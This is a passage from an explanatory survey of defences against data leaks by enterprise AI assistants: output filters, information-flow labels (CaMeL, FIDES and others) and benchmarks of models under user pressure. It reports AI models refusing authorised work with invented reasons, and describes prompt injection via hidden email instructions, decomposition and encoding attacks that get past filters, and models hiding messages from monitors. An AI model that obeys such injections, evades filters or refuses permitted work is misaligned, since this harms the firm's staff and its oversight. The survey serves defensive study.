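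Destination checks also aren't enough when the assistant's job is to send text to outsiders. When the HR manager replies to a job applicant, the address is legitimate, so the firm has to judge the content of the message. Amer and colleagues treat this as a separate, harder problem because the software has to decide whether the text is forbidden before it delivers the message.

### Blocking, redaction and human review

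Blocking an answer is the safest response to an alert but also the most wasteful, since the user loses the whole reply over one forbidden sentence. However, if a filter blocks only real secret codes, a user can confirm a guess by getting the assistant to repeat it and seeing whether the reply is blocked. Blocking anything in the same format as the codes prevents this but causes more false alarms.

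Redaction removes only the forbidden words, and a reader may be able to work them out from what remains. Rewriting the passage can be safer and more useful than leaving a gap. *PiSAs* (2026), a benchmark for agents that serve several users, tests a model that deletes some private details and replaces others with general statements that the task still needs. In one version, the model is given a list of exactly which facts are private. *PiSAs* treats those results as an upper limit, because a deployed system wouldn't normally have such a list. In a more realistic version, the model gets only broad categories of sensitive information.

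A human reviewer can consider circumstances that no policy mentions. The reviewer must be authorized to read the data, so at the firm this would be the HR manager, who probably has other duties. Reviewers can also improve the filter. *SafeGPT* (2026), a guardrail system for companies, collects human feedback for this purpose.

Most chat assistants show each word as the model produces it, which makes all three responses harder. In a sentence about the dismissals, the two names may come before the word that explains why they matter. The software can remove the sentence from the screen, but the analyst has already read it. Holding back the whole answer prevents this but delays it by six seconds if the model writes 300 words at 50 words a second. Checking each 20-word sentence separately cuts the delay to less than half a second, but the filter may miss a secret spread over several sentences.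 Sentence-by-sentence checking also produces more false alarms. If the filter wrongly flags 1% of harmless sentences, independently of one another, it will interrupt about 14% of harmless 15-sentence answers (1 − 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.14). A reasonable compromise is to release answers word by word only when all their sources are open to everyone.

The filter also has to check any other text the user can open. In an example from *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information* (2025), Qwen-3 14B refuses to name a secret project without a password, but the reasoning it writes before refusing contains both the name and the password. A filter that checked only the final answer would miss this leak.

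### Why most alerts are false

Suppose the assistant gives 100,000 answers, of which 100 contain a leak. A filter that detects 95% of leaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would catch 95 leaks and miss 5. It would also flag 999 of the 99,900 harmless answers, so only 95 of its 1,094 alerts, or about 9%, would be real.

This happens because leaks are rare, so even a small error rate on harmless answers produces far more alerts than the leaks do. For half the alerts to be real, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless answer in 1,050. At two minutes each, reviewing all 1,094 alerts would take more than 36 hours. If the filter instead blocks flagged answers without review, the firm loses about ten good answers for every leak it stops, which may be acceptable to protect salaries.

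The proportion also depends on what the firm does before the filter runs. In the table below, the filter is the same throughout.

| Where the firm uses the filter | Leaks | Caught | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On all 100,000 answers | 100 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| On all answers, after better permission checks have prevented 90 leaks | 10 | 9 or 10 | 1,000 | 1% |
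| Only on 2,000 answers that used restricted files, if these contain all the leaks | 100 | 95 | 19 | 83% |

Good permission checks therefore make the filter look worse, even though the firm is safer. Staff who see 99 false alarms for every real one may well stop taking alerts seriously. Filtering only answers that draw on restricted files is much more efficient, but it misses files whose permissions are too wide, which were one of the main reasons for having a filter.

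A second filter helps less than it would if the two filters' mistakes were independent, because the same paraphrase may get past both. With independent mistakes, two filters that each miss 5% of leaks would together miss 0.25%.

### Encoded answers and combined answers

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that a filter can't reliably judge what an answer means from the output alone. They assume that the model can rewrite its output in any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode the result, and that the filter doesn't know which codes the user knows. If the filter should block a salary, it should also block that salary in encoded form. But any string could be an encoded salary under some code, so the filter must either block everything or allow everything.

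This is a worst-case result. In its strict form, it doesn't cover a filter that also reads the user's request, which may contain the code, or one that reads the model's internal state. Models make mistakes with complicated codes, although being able to run programs helps. The proof also doesn't show how often honest users will see a leak. And a model can encode only data that it has, so access-aware retrieval still protects the salary file. Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the whole problem as a computer security problem and using tools such as access control.

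Amer and colleagues prove that if answers have a maximum length, a perfect filter exists for any policy, because the list of forbidden answers is finite (though nobody may know how to write it). This is compatible with the seemingly opposite result in *LLM Censorship*, where a string can be forbidden because of what a particular reader can decode, because Amer and colleagues define a policy as a fixed set of strings.

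Amer and colleagues show that when answers can be any length, a perfect filter exists only if an algorithm can decide whether any given answer is banned. An algorithm can do this for a ban on listed phrases, but not for a ban on programs that would do something harmful when run, which matters for assistants that write code. Even for the second kind of ban, the proof sets no minimum average error rate, so a filter could still be right nearly all the time in ordinary use.

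A user can also build a forbidden answer from permitted ones. Glukhov and colleagues show in their 2023 paper that, in the worst case, a model limited to two possible replies can still reveal a secret, because the user can extract it one binary digit at a time. Seventeen yes-or-no answers can identify any whole-pound salary below £131,072 (2¹⁷), and a filter that checks each answer separately would miss this because none of them contains a figure. The attack assumes that the model will cooperate. In other cases, the user must already know how the pieces fit together. A developer can prevent such attacks by restricting users to a small set of approved questions and answers, but this would remove most of what the assistant can do.

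### Small leaks that add up

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, measure how much an attacker learns from a series of harmless-looking answers. If p₀ is the attacker's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and p₁ is their confidence afterwards, the leakage is

p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀).

An increase in the attacker's confidence from 10% to 90% counts as 1.98 with natural logarithms, while an increase from 0.1% to 0.9% counts as only 0.02. Both are ninefold increases, but after the second the attacker still knows very little.

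In the experiment, one language model broke a forbidden question into smaller, harmless ones, put them to a larger model and combined the answers. Llama Guard 3, a content filter, checked the questions and replies. On biology questions, this method set off the filter less often than a conventional attack that tries to force a forbidden answer, and it extracted about twice as much information (0.95 against 0.43 with one attacking model, 0.59 against 0.28 with another). The forbidden questions were multiple-choice questions about hazardous science, where useful facts are spread over many harmless topics. Splitting up the question may help an attacker less when the target is a salary, which usually sits in one row of one file.

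Glukhov and colleagues then work out what a guarantee would cost. If each answer leaks at most ε, then k answers leak at most kε, plus a term for any dependence between them. To keep the total fixed, the system has to make ε smaller as the number of questions grows. One way is to return the real answer with probability

t = ε / (the largest leak that one answer could cause),

and an empty reply otherwise. If the firm allows a total leakage of 0.1 over ten questions, ε is 0.01. With a largest leak of 1.98, t is about 0.005, so even if the dependence term is zero the assistant gives a real answer about once in 200 questions.

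That would make the assistant useless for any question the mechanism covers. But the calculation assumes the worst possible attacker and, for each answer, ignores what the user has already learned. Glukhov and colleagues also give a more general limit, under which a system can remain useful if what honest users want to know has little to do with the secret. For example, an assistant can keep salaries confidential and still give useful answers about the holiday policy.

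An assistant can also combine facts without an attacker prompting it to. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?*, wrote 288 fictional cases in which a user's conversations with an assistant revealed something sensitive only when read together. One conversation might give an appointment date, another a booking code, and a third that the code refers to a counselling programme. The researchers then gave the assistant an ordinary task that didn't require the connection, and told it not to volunteer private facts. Depending on which of six memory systems it used, the assistant still stated the full connection in 6% to 14% of cases, counting only cases where it did so in at least two of three attempts. A filter for this would have to look for the connection, because each fact is harmless by itself.

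A firm has an advantage over the provider of a public chatbot because its users log in. It can record what the assistant has told each employee and check a new answer against that history. Few systems do this yet. Of the 56 papers on defences that Xu and colleagues surveyed, only two describe protection against leaks that build up over many queries.

### Filters with limited computing power

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that a filter may fail because it can't do enough computation. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to open, however many computers work on them. A language model chooses among likely words at random. The paper constructs a model that uses a locked message in place of these random choices, and its text looks statistically the same as ordinary text. No efficient filter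 can tell the two kinds of text apart, even one with more computing power than the model.

The theorem assumes that such puzzles exist, which cryptographers generally believe. It also requires a model built to hide messages, and it doesn't show that ordinary models do so. The harm in the proof comes from a process that can run far longer than the filter. That fits a business plan whose damage appears years later, but a leaked salary is useful only if the analyst can read it. Ball and colleagues also acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build when harmful output is easy to recognise. A salary in plain figures is easy to recognise if the filter has the list of salaries.

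The published version of *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) adds a test of two real filters, Llama Guard 2 and ShieldGemma, on 1,097 prompts designed to get round safety rules. Each filter checked both the prompts and the answers. Among the prompts that got past the first check, 59% to 67% of the answers also got past Llama Guard 2, and 83% to 90% got past ShieldGemma. These figures probably exaggerate the weakness of checking answers, because each filter checked only answers to prompts it had already failed to block. Both filters are small and look for harmful content, so the figures don't show how well a filter built around the firm's own files would work.

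Ball and colleagues conclude that filters without access to a model's internals can't make it safe. *NeuroFilter* (2026) instead describes a guardrail that uses the model's activations to protect private attributes, with rules on which user roles may learn each one. Ball and colleagues' theorem doesn't rule out this approach, but the firm would need access to the model's internals, which most providers of commercial models don't give their customers.

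### Raising the cost of a leak

Supporters of output filters can accept all these results and reply that a filter only has to make leaks rarer and attacks harder. They are clearly right about accidental leaks. An analyst who asks an ordinary question isn't inventing codes to get past the filter, and catching 95 of 100 such leaks is a real gain.

Against a deliberate user, a filter works much better if the firm acts on its alerts. Suppose each attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the filter, independently of the others. An analyst who can try 14 times without consequences has about a 51% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95¹⁴). If the firm suspends the account after three alerts, the chance falls to about 14% (1 − 0.95³). But with a false-alarm rate of 1%, an honest employee will also collect three alerts in about 300 questions, so someone has to review the alerts before the firm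 suspends anybody.

The size of the possible loss also matters. Amer and colleagues point out that if attackers make a share α of all requests, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per request is at least α × σ × λ. A low error rate on ordinary answers doesn't reduce this loss. If one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker and 5% of attacks succeed, a firm should expect half a successful attack per 100,000 requests. If each successful attack leaks a salary, at a loss of £2,000, the expected loss over those requests is £1,000, which the firm might accept. If it leaks a merger plan worth £10 million, the expected loss is £5 million, and the firm would do better not to give the assistant access to the plan.

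The 5% figure may be too low, because an attacker can look for whatever the filter misses. Xu and colleagues found that few defences had been tested against attackers who knew how the defence worked. An outsider who sends hostile email is also harder to deter than the analyst, because the outsider has no account to suspend and can write to every employee.

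## The view that data should carry labels that limit where it can go

A firm can't suspend an outsider who sends hostile email, but it can stop its assistant from sending that outsider restricted data. Access-aware retrieval doesn't do this, because it only checks whether the user may read a file. The HR manager may read the salary file, so the check passes, and the salaries become ordinary text in the model's input, with no limit on where they can be sent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) describes access control as a gate that can only allow or deny access. Its example is an agent that needs a secret key to publish software. The agent should send the key to only one server, but a gate can't enforce that.

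Information-flow control attaches restrictions to data as labels. Anything the model writes inherits the labels of its sources, and ordinary software checks those labels before an email, file or web request goes out. Unlike most output filters, this check doesn't depend on wording. If a hidden instruction makes an assistant disguise a revenue figure as a meeting date, the draft still carries the revenue report's label.

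### How labels combine

Dorothy Denning set out the theory in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). The order of the labels determines where data may flow. For example, public data may go into a secret file, but secret data may not go into a public one. Any two labels also have a combined label, which is the least restrictive label at least as strict as both. Data made from two sources gets their combined label. A set of labels with this structure is called a lattice.

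A confidentiality label can simply be the set of people who may read the data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, combine such labels by intersection:

readers(x and y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

Integrity labels record whether data comes from a trusted source. A result that draws on even one untrusted source is labeled untrusted. Siu and colleagues give models similar source labels in SUDOBENCH but leave most of the decisions to the model, whereas here software enforces the labels. A more detailed integrity label lists everyone who could have written the data. This would help if the analyst planted hidden text in a shared document. A rule that trusts all internal files would miss the text, but the detailed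 label would include the analyst's name.

In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined a strict standard called noninterference. A system meets it if secret inputs do not affect what people without clearance can observe. If the firm's system met this standard, someone could change every figure in the salary file and the outsider would still receive the same emails. The standard covers indirect signals as well as copied text. An assistant that replied to an applicant only when a certain salary exceeded £50,000 would fail, even if the reply never mentioned pay.

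### The salary file and the outsider's email

Suppose only three people in HR are allowed to read the salary file. An outsider sends the HR manager an email containing a hidden instruction to send back the salaries. The manager asks an AI assistant to look up an engineer's salary and then deal with the email.

| Data | Who may read it | Integrity |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's request | Anyone | Trusted |
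| The salary file | The three people in HR | Trusted |
| The outsider's email | The HR manager and the outsider | Untrusted |
| Anything the model writes after reading all of these | The HR manager | Untrusted |

If the model now tries to send the outsider a message, the software applies two rules. The confidentiality rule allows a message only if every recipient may read everything that went into it, but the outsider may not read the salary file. The integrity rule allows an action only if nothing untrusted influenced it, but the outsider's untrusted email influenced this one. The software therefore blocks even a message that only thanks the outsider for writing.

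*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) allows a message that passes either rule. The manager can therefore email a salary offer to a candidate who can't open the salary file, as long as the assistant has read nothing untrusted. In that case, the software can treat the message as the manager's own decision. Once the assistant has read the outsider's email, the software can no longer treat the message that way.

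The confidentiality rule can also keep salaries from the analyst, but only if the software treats every answer as a message to the person who asked. Costa and colleagues check only the agent's use of tools and treat replies to the user as harmless. They note that a designer can check replies too, and a firm whose staff have different permissions would need to. Labels copied from ACLs also have the same weaknesses as ACLs, including that files can be shared too widely and that a mixed file, such as HR's hiring plan, has only one set of permissions.

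### CaMeL: planning before reading

The example also shows why labels are awkward to use with language models. Software can't reliably tell which parts of the input a model used, so a cautious system gives everything the model writes the combined label of everything it has read. Once the assistant has read one outside email, it can do very little. CaMeL and FIDES address this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

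*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to split an assistant between two models (Willison, 2025, *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*). In the 2023 design, a privileged model plans the work and can use tools but never reads outside content, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. That design leaves one weakness. If the HR manager wants to send interview times to an applicant whose address is in an email, a hidden instruction could make the quarantined model return the attacker's address.

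In CaMeL, the privileged model receives only the manager's request and writes a short program for it in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the email, has the quarantined model extract an address, and sends the interview times to that address. A custom interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each use of a tool, it checks those records against the firm's policies. Here the address came from an email, so unless it was already trusted, the manager would be asked to approve the message. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they only describe data.

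A hidden instruction to fetch the salary file would have no effect, because no step in the program fetches that file. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this guarantee control-flow integrity. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the program runs, but can't add a branch.

The guarantee doesn't automatically extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues protected each of three agents with CaMeL, but an instruction hidden in a database still caused the agents to send applicants' details to an outside address. The coordinating agent had copied text from the database into its request to the messaging agent, which treated that text as a trusted instruction. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains data from a tool, and data keeps its labels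 when it passes between agents.

Most tests of these systems use AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack accounts. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun of CaMeL in which none of 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack, while SecureClaw, a rival system that let a few attacks through, completed 59. The rerun used an adapted version of CaMeL, which may have completed fewer tasks than the original.

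In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) show how much CaMeL's policies reduce the number of tasks it completes. They tried 16 banking tasks three times each with two different models. With the policies off, CaMeL completed 67% of the tasks with one model and 71% with the other, compared with 37.5% with the policies on. Five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off, and none did with them on. In this test, the policies stopped a few attacks but reduced the number of completed tasks by nearly half. CaMeL's separation of its own two models stopped the other attacks, partly because about two-thirds of the attacks needed a step that the user's task would never include. However, AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, and an attacker who had studied CaMeL would probably get more attacks past the separation alone.

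The separation itself also lowers task completion, because the privileged model has to write code for handling a tool's results before anyone has seen them. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect on a different set of professional tasks, with the policies off. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. CaMeL also used 2.8 times as much input text and 2.7 times as much output text as an unprotected agent on a typical AgentDojo task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

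### FIDES: tracking labels at every step

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the model choose each action after seeing the result of the last one, as in an ordinary agent. It doesn't require a complete plan at the start. FIDES keeps one label that covers everything the model has read so far. If a tool returns data with a stricter label than that, FIDES stores the data in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.

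Suppose the HR manager asks the assistant to add any meeting requested in the latest email to the calendar. FIDES hides the email's text in a variable. The planning model queries a quarantined model to check whether the email requests a meeting, and limits the answer to yes or no. If the answer is yes, the planning model has the quarantined model put the date and time into another variable, then passes that variable to the calendar without reading it. The planning model can also open a variable and read the full text, but everything it does afterwards carries the stricter label.

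FIDES includes the type of answer in the label. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among n options at most log₂ n bits. A policy can allow the planning model to act on a short answer from an untrusted email because so few bits can't hold an attacker's instructions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

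| Setting | Ordinary agent, no label checks | Ordinary agent with label checks | FIDES with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Without label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against the ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks, none succeeded against either, apart from a few that the benchmark counted as successes but that broke no policy. Once the checks are on, hiding the data mainly lets the agent finish more tasks. Travel tasks were the exception, because most of the tools they used could run safely after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

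The researchers applied the "untrusted" label to every field that any AgentDojo attack used. A firm wouldn't know in advance where attacks would come from. The result therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are right, but not how often a firm would get the labels right.

### Systems from 2026

Newer systems keep labels for longer or try to complete more tasks. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) covers assistants that remember earlier work. An assistant might save an invoice on Monday and pay it on Tuesday. By then, an ordinary system may have lost the record that the account number came from an outsider. SPA stores the invoice with its labels, and on Tuesday the planning model receives only a description of the stored data. SPA also checks the labels throughout the plan before carrying out the first step. No attacks succeeded on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with linked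 requests.

Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori in a small programming language that tracks labels on every value. Randori first tests its plan in a practice environment with no real data, so it can correct mistakes without reading anything untrusted. Two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, an attacker had replaced the contents of a file before the user told the agent to pay whatever the file said.

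*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) combines data types and labels to check programs that agents write. Unlike Willison's quarantined model, a model in this system that has read untrusted text can still use tools, within the limits its labels set. The table includes TypeGuard, the version of this system that Garby and colleagues compare with their own.

| System | Test | Completed with label checks off | Completed with label checks on |
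|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Banking, GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 37.5% |
| FIDES | Banking, GPT-4o | 65.0% | 52.5% |
| SPA | All of AgentDojo | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| SPA | AgentDojo with linked requests | 62.5% | 35.3% |
| TypeGuard | Slack | 71.4% | 38.1% |
| Randori | Banking, GPT-5.2 | – | 75.0% |

The systems used different models and policies, so the drop within each row is more informative than the differences between rows. Randori does well partly because it can decide, when it writes the plan, to treat certain untrusted data as trusted. Without this option, its completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with one model and from 65% to 54% with another.

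### When labels spread too far

Combining labels can only shrink the set of permitted readers. If a colleague may read 80% of the firm's files and the assistant summarizes five chosen at random, the chance that the colleague may read the summary is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. With ten files it is about 11%. Files that people use together often have similar permissions, so the real chances would usually be higher, but an assistant that remembers everything will keep accumulating restrictions, which researchers call label creep.

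Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated label creep in groups of agents that share work. Each task had 20 steps, some of which brought in sensitive data. An agent that received sensitive data kept the label for the rest of the task. With five agents and four sensitive steps, the share of steps labeled sensitive was about 5 percentage points higher when messages went through a central coordinator than when agents were linked directly, because the coordinator picked up labels from data that it only passed on. Labels spread less when there were more agents or when a few agents held all the sensitive tools. Even the best arrangement left many harmless steps labeled sensitive, and the researchers conclude that a system also needs a way to remove labels.

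Software can also estimate which inputs actually affected an output. *Sightline* (2026) removed half of the unnecessary labels from an agent's actions this way, with a miss rate of 3.9%. Each miss removes a label that the data should have kept, so the firm loses the certainty that made labels attractive. Costa and colleagues describe a safer method, in which the software finds the messages that mattered and has the model answer again using only those, so the new answer needs only their labels. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests replacing fixed labels with estimates of how much information each output carries about each source. The firm would then have to set a limit on that amount.

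### Who sets the labels and who relaxes them

A firm can get many labels automatically. ACLs show who may read a file, and an email's address lines show who received it. Policies take more work because, as the CaMeL paper warns, users have to write them and keep them up to date. Willison quotes this warning and says that anything requiring ordinary users to think about such security policies "makes me deeply nervous".

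Some tasks are impossible unless somebody relaxes a label. Declassifying data lets more people read it, as when HR publishes the average salary. Endorsement means treating untrusted data as trusted, as when the manager confirms that an email really is from a supplier. Systems usually ask the user to approve these changes, but as in participant-aware access control, the user may not read the requests. In some tasks, such as adding a meeting from an email, untrusted content has to determine the action. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes such tasks as the deepest open problem in this area. Nobody has a general account of which of them an agent can do safely.

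Kolluri and colleagues reply that labels reduce the number of approval requests. Many agents already ask for approval before every important action, and labels show which actions don't need it. Their agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by telling the planning model which labels and policies apply, so the model can avoid steps that need approval. On AgentDojo, this cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.9. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a whole document. If an email lists ten tasks, the user endorses the email once instead of approving ten actions.

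The manager may give that approval without seeing text hidden in the email. If a message only has to pass one of the two checks, endorsing a hostile email would make everything the assistant had read trusted again, and the assistant could then send out the salaries. Requiring both checks would prevent this, but it would also block the legitimate salary offer to a candidate. Garby and colleagues keep the two kinds of label separate and prove that endorsing data in their system never weakens its protection of secrets. Prudentia leaves out general declassification, because whether to release private data depends heavily on the situation. Instead, it asks the user to approve each message.

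*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a system that labels each sensitive record with its owner. Software outside the agent's model intercepts every attempt to write or share data. If the agent has used a protected record, a separate model compares the record with the proposed message and decides whether the message reveals it. This second model sees none of the conversation, so the person asking can't argue with it. In tests with eight kinds of attack, between 0% and 3.3% of protected items leaked. The agent completed 72.4% of ordinary tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of five other defences.

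This lets a harmless thank-you note through even after the agent has read a secret. But the final decision again depends on a model recognising a disclosure, and like any output filter, it could miss a paraphrase. The labels help because they identify exactly which records the model should look for. Shim and colleagues didn't try to protect against prompt injection, so the HR manager's assistant would still need another defence against the outsider's email.

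### Signals that labels miss

An assistant can reveal a secret through what it does as well as what it writes. If it replies to an applicant today when a salary is above £50,000 and tomorrow when it isn't, the timing can reveal whether the salary is above that amount, even though neither reply contains salary data. FIDES doesn't track this kind of signal because it enforces explicit secrecy, a weaker standard than noninterference that covers only data moving directly from one place to another. Costa and colleagues argue that full noninterference would be too restrictive, because an agent that had read a secret could then hardly use any tool whose effects an outsider might see. Designers of web browsers and phone security systems have accepted the same compromise.

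CaMeL tracks some indirect signals, but Garby and colleagues found gaps. When a program skips a step because of a secret value, CaMeL doesn't label what that step would have changed, so an unchanged value can reveal the secret. CaMeL also retries after some failures, and the code that restarts it is outside the part that tracks labels. Whether an attempt failed can reveal one bit of a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal a whole salary. CaMeL's designers had already demonstrated two side channels in their system and acknowledged that it was vulnerable to such attacks.

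Garby and colleagues respond with a machine-checked proof that every program in their language satisfies a form of noninterference. The proof applies even to programs that a model writes while the agent is running, provided the developer has labelled the sources correctly and placed checks on the tools. A secret can still affect whether a program finishes, and the proof doesn't cover timing.

These channels are slow, and an attacker usually has to influence the agent's program to use them. A simpler attack is a hostile email that misleads the person reading the assistant's summary. If the HR manager concludes from the summary that the auditors need the salary file, the manager may send it from an ordinary mail program, where the assistant's labels have no effect.

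## Whether models and filters hold when the user pushes

The analyst can cause a leak without an outsider's involvement by arguing with the assistant. If the assistant has read HR's hiring plan on the analyst's behalf, the analyst can try to get the names of the two people facing dismissal by claiming to have approval, saying the matter is urgent, or asking repeatedly. These tactics don't work against access-aware retrieval, but they may well work against a trained model or an output filter, which has to make the right decision every time.

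### Judging requests when nobody argues

A model can't reliably resist pressure if it can't tell a permitted request from a forbidden one. Siu and colleagues tested this in SUDOBENCH with 135 pairs of scenarios, set in a fictional consulting firm with six staff. The two scenarios in each pair contain the same request for the same file and differ only in whether the request is authorised. A model earns a "joint pass" only if it carries out the authorised request and declines the unauthorised one, so a model that refuses everything scores zero.

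In 45 of the pairs, a verified user, like the analyst, asks for something that the session may or may not permit, such as an HR file that only the head of strategy can open. In the other 90, the request comes from a document that the agent reads. The test covered ten leading models from spring 2026 and varied how much information they had about who the requester was and what the requester was allowed to do.

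| What the model was told | Joint pass | Acted in both halves | Acted in neither half | Acted only in the forbidden half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about authorisation | 5.8% | 55.2% | 34.4% | 4.7% |
| Who wrote each document | 20.1% | 43.0% | 34.3% | 2.5% |
| What the session permits | 45.9% | 15.1% | 37.4% | 1.6% |
| Both | 49.3% | 13.6% | 36.2% | 0.9% |

In the first row, the two halves look identical to the model, so the 5.8% is random variation in its behaviour. With full information, the models refused 86% of forbidden requests, up from 40%. They still failed 37% of the authorised ones, barely fewer than the 39% they failed with no information.

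Siu and colleagues then calculated that joint pass would rise only to 63% if other software blocked every unauthorised action, because blocking wrong actions doesn't add the missing ones. For requests like the analyst's, that software would check an access control list.

The averages combine models with very different results. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused 98% to 100% of forbidden requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorised ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of forbidden ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only model that refused more than 90% of forbidden requests and completed more than 70% of authorised ones.

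In an audit of 500 failed authorised requests, the model refused 22% because the data was sensitive ("this is HR data"), without mentioning anyone's permissions. In another 12%, it said an authorisation was missing, though nothing in its input indicated this. Adding the list of permissions made the first kind of refusal less common and the second more common, so the HR manager would still be refused, but for a different stated reason. With full information, 15% of the failures weren't refusals but conversations that hit the test's five-turn limit, so 37% is an upper limit on deliberate refusals.

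SUDOBENCH excludes direct jailbreaks, in which a user tries to talk the model out of its rules. Its users ask once and don't argue, so it measures judgment more than resistance to persuasion. Refusing 86% of forbidden requests under these conditions is a weak starting point for dealing with users who push back.

### False approvals, urgency and role-play

*Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI assistants still protect restricted data when users push for it. Its benchmark, Muses-Bench, includes 216 scenarios in which an assistant controls access to a resource such as a salary database. The assistant's prompt lists the people who may have the data. Simulated users, some on the list and some not, then talk to it for up to ten rounds. Depending on the test condition, those without permission falsely claim authorisation, say the request is urgent,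 play a role, or use no special tactic. The privacy score is the share of unauthorised users who get nothing. The utility score is the share of authorised users who receive exactly what they asked for.

Scores were similar in all four conditions, so the tactic mattered less than the length of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 99% for privacy on its first reply and 78% on its last. The newer Claude Sonnet 5 fell from 99.7% to 91.1% over ten rounds. In one published failure, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an unauthorised user access to a vault, then revealed a session identifier it was supposed to protect while still saying that access was prohibited. It seems to have applied the rule to the vault but not to its contents.

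In these conversations, the attacker and the authorised users talk to one assistant together. The researchers also reran the scenarios for four models with one person in each conversation. This second experiment is more relevant to the example firm, where staff would mostly use the assistant alone.

| Model | Privacy, shared conversation | Privacy, attacker alone | Utility, shared conversation | Utility, authorised user alone |
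|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3% | 89.6% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0% | 68.1% | 60.3% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.2% | 94.0% | 55.1% | 63.4% |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9% | 88.5% | 89.6% | 98.8% |

GPT-5.2 had a perfect privacy score in conversations shared with legitimate users, but it leaked in about a third of conversations when an attacker talked to it alone. Nearly all of those leaks came after the first reply, so a test that asked only one question would have missed them. Yang and colleagues think the presence of legitimate users kept reinforcing the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less in private than in shared conversations. Either result would be hard to predict from the shared conversations, so a firm should test an assistant in the setting where its staff will use it.

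Muses-Bench gives the assistant a short list of names to follow, but most of a firm's rules are less simple. *CoSec* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that had to work out much of the boundary for themselves. Each agent worked for one person in one or more groups, with its own memory, files and tools, and a general instruction to keep information to its intended audience. In 52 of the 208 scenarios, another participant pressured the agent directly. The tactics included false approvals, impersonation, urgency, and requests for a "safe" summary that would still identify somebody. The table shows how often the agent disclosed protected information under this pressure. OpenClaw, Hermes and Codex are the programs that connect each model to its files and tools.

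| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 25.0% | 61.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.8% | 57.7% | – |
| GLM 5.2 | 50.0% | 65.4% | – |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 51.9% | 82.7% | – |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 71.2% | – | – |
| DeepSeek 4.1 Flash | 84.6% | 94.2% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 63.5% | 40.4% |

The average is 59.9%. Each figure is based on only 52 scenarios, so a gap of ten points could easily be chance, but every model that ran in both OpenClaw and Hermes leaked more in Hermes. The surrounding program therefore affects what a model reveals, so choosing a careful model is not enough.

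GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9% for privacy in Muses-Bench, but under direct pressure in CoSec it disclosed protected information in 40% or 64% of scenarios, depending on the program. Part of the gap probably comes from the missing list of names. CoSec also counts paraphrases as leaks, while Muses-Bench checks mainly for exact secrets. CoSec's automatic scoring may slightly overstate leaks. A manual check of 192 results found that it had missed no leaks but had wrongly reported one in about 6% of harmless cases.

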